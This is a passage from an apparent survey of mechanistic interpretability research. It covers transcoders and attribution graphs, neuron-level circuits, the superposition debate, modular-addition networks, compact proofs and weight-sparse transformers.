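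All the parts were present in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models followed swapped word labels better, with the margin rising from −0.03 to 1.05 nats, but no new component appeared. The readers and the heads that suppress the meaning of the label words each became stronger as a group. Instruction tuning left much of the mechanism in place. In the tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the same 189 heads kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples.

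Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed, apart from the one about longer prompts. They expected that removing the seven heads that write most directly to the logits would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, not clearly different from zero. They expected to find at most ten extra heads in the last search, but found 37. They also expected training on prompts with many examples, where favouring the latest label hurts performance, to strengthen the brakes. Instead, the brakes hardly changed and the readers became about three times as important.

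The account covers short sentences, single-token labels, two classes and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao state that they have not tested it on instructions, long tasks or pairings among many classes. Learning from examples includes a wider range of tasks, and others appear to need different mechanisms. For example, a model asked for the capital of Peru after seeing "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" cannot copy the answer from a slot, because "Lima" is not in the prompt.

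Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied five tasks of this more open kind in Gemma-2 2B, including naming capital cities, capitalising words and putting verbs into the past tense. They first let information flow only from each example's input to its output and from there to the end of the prompt, much as in the slot account. This preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and capitalising words. When they added connections between examples, every task reached at least 90% of the model's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Different tasks needed different connections, but the connections chosen in the 2-billion-parameter model also preserved at least 90% of the accuracy of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

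## Explaining one prompt at a time with features and neurons

The circuits described so far consist mainly of attention heads, and they either include MLPs as whole blocks or omit them. That leaves out much of what a language model does. When a model answers "Lima" to a prompt that doesn't contain the word, the name must come from the model's weights, most of which are in the MLPs. Since 2025, researchers have traced such answers through units much smaller than heads, usually on one prompt at a time. They disagree about whether those units should be the model's own neurons or features that a second network learns from the model's activations.

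### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

The case for learned features rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

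A later component can read each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still show which features are present but halve their strengths. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out. Sharing dimensions therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and how accurately a feature can be read depends on what else is in the text.

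If the two axes are neurons, the first neuron responds to all three features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemanticity with superposition. Two features along the diagonals, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, make both neurons polysemantic without any superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features. Conversely, the residual stream could hold features in superposition even if every neuron writing to it responded to only one feature.

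### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. It computes feature strengths $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that sets most of them to zero, and then approximately reconstructs $x$ from the remaining features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once.

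An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the step from one point to the next. Thousands of neurons with nonlinear responses lie between the features before an MLP and the features after it. A transcoder learns the step across the MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input through sparse features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder.

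Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell$, the reconstructed MLP output is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

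The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. It had 235 features active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

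Those errors add up across layers. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since it used tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

### How an attribution graph works

Because this replacement is too inaccurate to use directly, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They fix all attention shares and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. They also add an error node at each layer and position, containing the exact difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. These corrections guarantee that the new version gives the same output as the model, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

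An attribution graph shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs, with arrows for their effects on each other. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is therefore a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The target's total input is the sum of these effects.

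Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1. It receives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from an error node, for a total of 3. The Dallas feature accounts for two thirds of that. The graph also predicts the effects of interventions. Reversing the sign of the Dallas feature's activation changes the total to $-2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = -1$, so the Texas feature should switch off. We can't trace the source of the 0.4, because error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation.

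Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each effect and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled effects, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three, and the total influence along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, they measured how much of the input to the important nodes still came from nodes in the graph, counting everything pruned as error. This completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. (The term differs from completeness in the indirect object study, where it concerned damage to the circuit.)

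A stricter score counts only the influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. One unpruned graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 on this measure, because errors enter at every step. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from error nodes, only $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence in a two-step chain comes from the prompt.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

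The researchers labelled the features in the graph by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a group labelled "say Austin". The "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step reasoning and the shortcut at once.

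To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features in the real model to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

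The swap is the best evidence here because it shows that later steps can use the state features from another prompt. Some swaps to places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Some of the other agreement was automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues note that they usually altered whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also held attention fixed during these tests.

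In a broader check, the graph's influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Making the same change to the local replacement and the real model had similar results one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Graphs therefore predict the effects of an intervention better just after it than many layers later.

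Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have collaborated on replicating and extending the method.

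### A graph for each prompt

An attribution graph is a one-prompt account. Another prompt will have different attention shares and error nodes, and often different features, even when the step looks the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Merging features by hand can conceal these differences, because a group labelled "say a capital" may contain different features on different prompts.

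A feature's effect can also depend on its position within a text. Haiku completed the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features at the line break and activated a "green" feature, the final word's probabilities changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

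Another problem is that the graph normally shows only the features active on a prompt, but an explanation can also depend on inactive ones. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone unknown, the explanation has to include why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. A researcher who doesn't know which comparison to make has little chance of finding the right feature among tens of millions of inactive ones.

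The method can fail on unusual text. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The refusal features were visible at the end of the prompt, but their origin was not. This failure matters because a reliable explanation would be most useful in unfamiliar contexts.

### Why the model looked where it did

Holding attention fixed leaves out one of the main ways context changes a model's behaviour. A graph can show what a head carried from one token to another, but it cannot show why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again. Their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but it omits the matching of the two "Aunts", which is central to how an induction head works.

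The researchers had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", without showing how the model selected 1945 as the correct year. Further work found three features that were active on the correct option and influenced the answer. The researchers say that in many cases like this their graphs are "essentially useless".

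Gao and Gao's prompts would probably pose a similar problem. A graph with fixed attention could show label information moving to the end of the prompt, but it would not explain how the circuit selects which labels to read. That selection is the circuit's main function, and it happens in the attention scores.

Attention scores can be traced too, although the method is more complicated. A score is a product of a query and a key. Suppose the vector at the query's position is a sum of features $a_i u_i$ and the vector at the key's position is a sum of features $b_j v_j$. Then the score splits into one term for each pair:

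$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K v_j).$$

In a hypothetical attention head for the history question, an "answer needed" feature on the query side might pair with an "option" feature at all three answers and add 1 to each score. It might also pair with a "correct answer" feature at 1945 and add 3 there. The scores are then 1, 4 and 1, and 1945 gets $e^4/(e^4 + 2e) \approx 91\%$ of the attention on the options. The first pair raises all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect how that attention is divided among them.

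Ameisen and colleagues outlined this approach in 2025 and warned that the number of feature pairs grows quadratically. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs for each head and each pair of positions. Several heads may also produce an effect jointly, so that none of them is informative alone. Attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. Gao and Gao's gate increased attention to the matching labels by lowering the first token's score, so tracing only the labels' own scores would have missed it.

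Franco and colleagues later traced attention back to earlier components instead of learned features, and this showed that the order of the names changes the signals a name mover head relies on. A graph with fixed attention would not have shown this, because the head copies the same kind of information whatever the order.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied attention heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend little on the particular words. Their softmax denominator stays close to its average, so researchers can estimate it once from a sample text. Together, several such heads then act as a linear summary of the surrounding passage. The study used this approximation to find first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method explains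 how context reaches a neuron without requiring a new graph for every prompt, but it does not cover heads that attend to particular content.

### From graphs to weights

A more general account might start from the model's weights, because they do not change between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a "virtual weight" $V_{ij}$ between two transcoder features, which measures how strongly feature $i$'s output weights match feature $j$'s input weights. Unlike the connections in an attribution graph, the virtual weight leaves out everything that passes through attention.

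Virtual weights have an interference problem. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the source's average activation, counting the moments when the target is most active most heavily:

$$V^{\text{adj}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

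A source with a weight of 5 that is never active alongside the target gets an adjusted weight of 0. A source with a weight of 0.5 that has an activation of 4 whenever the target is active gets an adjusted weight of 2. The adjustment makes many more connections interpretable. However, a source that always switches the target off is also never active alongside it, so it gets an adjusted weight of 0 even though its connection may be the most important. The adjustment also averages over a dataset, so it gives little weight to connections that matter only in rare contexts.

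The approach worked best for adding two numbers below 100, where the researchers could test all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Haiku tracks the final digits while others track the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92. Across all the problems, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

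Within this narrow range, the separate graphs came closer to explaining the task as a whole, except for the role of attention. The researchers could check each addition feature against every possible problem, which is impossible for a feature such as refusal. Even so, they made numerous mistakes when they labelled the addition features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5.

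### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the model. Tracing the model's own neurons would avoid this error, but it would be useful only if few enough neurons matter and people can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features considerably more interpretable than neurons with weak activations set to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this comparison was unfair because it did not simply replace the transcoder with neurons and keep the rest of the tracing method the same.

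They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference.

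Two changes account for most of the improvement over earlier attempts. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's own activation, whereas many studies had used the MLP's output, after the final matrix mixes the neurons together. This alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also switched to a better way of estimating each neuron's effect from gradients, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

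The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many for anyone to follow in a diagram, whereas a list of 200 neurons is short enough to read.

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons, in the chat version of the same Llama model. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, automatic tracing selected 257. They then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with a different method. Strengthening or reversing each group changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the "state" group. The agreement between the two studies is impressive, although the researchers knew which groups they hoped to find when they chose the 23 neurons.

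One neuron, automatically described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a consistent role beyond a single prompt. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence for a stable step within this range of questions. But the tracing method also holds attention fixed, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

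### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata goes further and disputes that superposition explains why neurons looked so confusing. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In another example, the network appeared to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later recovery, but he finds that no later neuron reads that combination.

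His experiments on image networks are more informative than these reinterpretations. When he made standard improvements to InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. Neurons in the small networks represented broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger networks split into particular kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of room, the small ones should have had the most arbitrary neurons.

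Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire extra functions by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In his audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He stresses that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

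The history of the "diy" neuron explains why its functions are related, but related functions do not amount to a fixed role. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". Predicting its responses still requires the full list of branches, or a rule for generating them.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the Goodfire researcher's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. He also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

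Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This does not necessarily contradict the 90% figure, which is about individual neurons. Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* gives his position some support. In its first part, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neurons by what they add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by an activation that can be positive or negative. The context changes the activation but not the vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two contexts that seem unrelated, when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated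 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Facts are still spread over many neurons, and usually many of those neurons have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. In the second part, which tests practical uses, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. These neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

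### Modes of a neuron

Tigges and colleagues developed a systematic way to describe neurons that do several things. For each text that activates a neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. This yields a small subcircuit around the neuron for each text, and they group similar subcircuits into modes. Sorting the texts by topic instead can be misleading, as the "John" neuron shows. Most neurons in the Qwen model they studied have only one mode, or one that has far more causal influence than the rest.

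They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it predicts the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Simulating strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions do more than summarise old examples.

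The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because the comparison was with random text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag at most one. A harder test would compare passages about Colorado with passages about Utah.

Modes fit contextualism well, but they are an explanation rather than a list of exceptions only if someone can predict which mode will occur in a new text, as Burnston's organising principles require. Because modes come from the subcircuits that drive a neuron, they at least suggest where a rule for predicting them might come from, unlike a list compiled from topics alone.

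The Colorado neuron also fires occasionally for tornadoes, but saying so records the exception without explaining it. Both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado", so the neuron may have begun by detecting those letters and later specialised, much as the "diy" neuron did. This guess may well be wrong, but it can be tested because it predicts some response to "desperado" and "avocado". If those predictions fail and no other rule works, researchers have to list the tornado mode as a separate exception.

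A few exceptions per neuron would be manageable if they were independent. If one neuron in ten needs a rule for switching between two modes, a circuit of 257 neurons needs about 26 rules. But if the effect of one neuron's mode depends on the modes of the others, there are $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) combinations. Accurate descriptions of single neurons cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

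Much of the information that selects a neuron's mode must also reach the neuron through attention, which these tracing methods hold fixed. A rule for predicting modes would therefore have to cover attention.

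## Small and sparse networks described almost whole

Large language models are hard to explain completely, partly because they have so many parts and do so many things. Some researchers have therefore studied networks that are tiny, perform a single task or have very few connections. These should be the easiest networks to explain without leaving out anything important.

### Addition on a circle

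In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 30, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

The network learned to treat numbers as angles. At frequency $k$, it places the number $n$ on a circle at an angle of $360° \times kn/113$. With $k = 14$, and ignoring full turns, 100 is at about 140.2° and 30 is at 258.0°. The angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is exactly where 17 is. The network does this with sines and cosines. If the two angles are $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ in radians, it uses identities such as

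$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

One circle separates the answers poorly. At frequency 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998 because it lies at almost the same angle. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

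Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for this account. The embeddings, attention and neuron activations all rose and fell periodically with the input numbers. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits almost exactly matched sines and cosines at the five frequencies. The predicted formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the real logits with the formula's values lowered the error on new sums. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

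The task involves hardly any context. Every input is two numbers, each with 113 possible values, followed by an equals sign, so researchers can check all $113^2 = 12{,}769$ inputs. No part of the network is used for any other task, and there is no earlier sentence that could change what a part does.

### The clock and the pizza

Even for this task, the explanation of one network did not fit every similar network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and found another, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform. The Pizza network takes the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in a direction that depends on the sum, and the MLP converts this direction into an answer. The score becomes

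$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With only one circle, the Pizza should therefore fail on such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the trained network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular differences between the numbers. Three circles together reached 91.4%. For isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

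Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are all versions of one algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves one answer. Similarly, 10 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. They found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

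The shared algorithm better summarises what these networks have in common, but the difference between Clock and Pizza still matters for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after damage. The MLP's step also needs explaining. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the Pizza's MLP does by running it on every input, which did not show how its neurons do it.

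The choice of units can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Networks that multiply numbers modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, unlike those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers analysing multiplication with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The networks use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the embeddings became sparse and the neurons fell into clear groups.

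### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test of understanding, which is whether an explanation helps prove that a network reaches a given accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about a network's structure can guarantee 95% accuracy only by running it on at least 95% of the inputs, because the network might get any untested input wrong. A shorter proof has to use something about how the network works.

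"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if the head had to choose between one 41 and one 40, the 41 would get about 77% of the attention.

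There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One of the shorter proofs checks only sequences that contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other value. This is enough because, for these transformers, a model that is right on all the simpler versions of a sequence must also be right on the original sequence. Still shorter proofs also rely on the learned mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

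| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder bounds on sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy was 99.9% throughout, so the lower figures measure what the researchers could prove. The last two proofs take about the same amount of compute, but the better one doubles the guarantee because it uses more knowledge about the model, namely which quantities barely vary. Across models, guarantees also tended to be tighter when the simplified description of attention was closer to the real weights.

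The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover terms with no describable pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and fifty leftover terms can each raise or lower the lead by up to 0.05. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by no more than about 0.35 in total. But a proof has to allow for an input on which all fifty reduce the lead, by as much as 2.5 in total, so it can't guarantee the right answer even though the model may never make a mistake.

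In a model with only one layer, researchers simplified several weight matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. The estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so their proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Ablation studies avoid the problem by replacing the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out with typical values, but they can't rule out a rare context in which those parts matter.

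*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations found by any method, because the proofs measure both accuracy and simplicity. But a description can be correct and useful without leading to a good proof. Gross and colleagues, for example, knew that the head copies but could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying.

### A network with 432 parameters

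The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, now looks for good estimates instead of worst-case guarantees. For ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), researchers trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters on simple tasks. They consider a network's accuracy explained if they can estimate it by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. To be useful, the estimate should be at least as precise as one made by running the network on random examples, using the same amount of computation.

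Their stricter standard, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits. It adds up the unexplained coincidences the explanation relies on and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given the explanation. An explanation gives full understanding if the total is no larger than the amount of selection training applied to the weights. In a network with 10 parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers, the researchers checked the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits) and two near-equalities (22 bits). The total of 40 bits seemed plausible for the amount of training, and their estimated error rate of one in 13,000 was close to the measured rate.

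The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432 and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its 16 neurons calculate the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. For example, the maximum of 3, 9 and 7 becomes 7 if 9 is left out, but stays 9 if 3 or 7 is left out.

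The researchers could describe five neurons this way, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. They also built a network by hand that uses the same idea and reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, or account for the errors in their approximations. So knowing an algorithm that would solve the task was not enough to explain how the trained network solves it.

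ARC's failure to meet its own standard makes full localisation look a long way off for language models, which can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo and a vast number of others. It doesn't mean that most circuit studies are wrong, because they use a lower standard.

### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from Gao and Gao) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

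The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and pruned the model separately for each task. They used optimisation to choose which nodes to keep, and held the other nodes at their average values over the training data. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. For each task, they sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

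One circuit closes a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP reads the opening mark and writes to two channels of the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a head in a later layer uses the first channel as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the text between.
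3. The head copies the value of the second channel to the final position.
4. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

This explains selection as well as copying, which attribution graphs with fixed attention cannot do. But the two neurons and two attention channels at its centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. The researchers found that only some of the nodes kept exactly one meaning across the training data.

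Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head responds if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average is an unreliable measure of the number of brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one among 10.

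The OpenAI researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested. Both predictions were right, and the first also held in the model before pruning. This is much better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict how new contexts would change the answer. But the diagram leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers also doubt they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

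On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well overall. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but also made it less capable. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and the model more capable. So far, the method has been hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

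In a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". One diagram therefore covers every prompt in a task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. The diagram still doesn't fully describe what the nodes do across all Python code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

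### When pruning changes the mechanism

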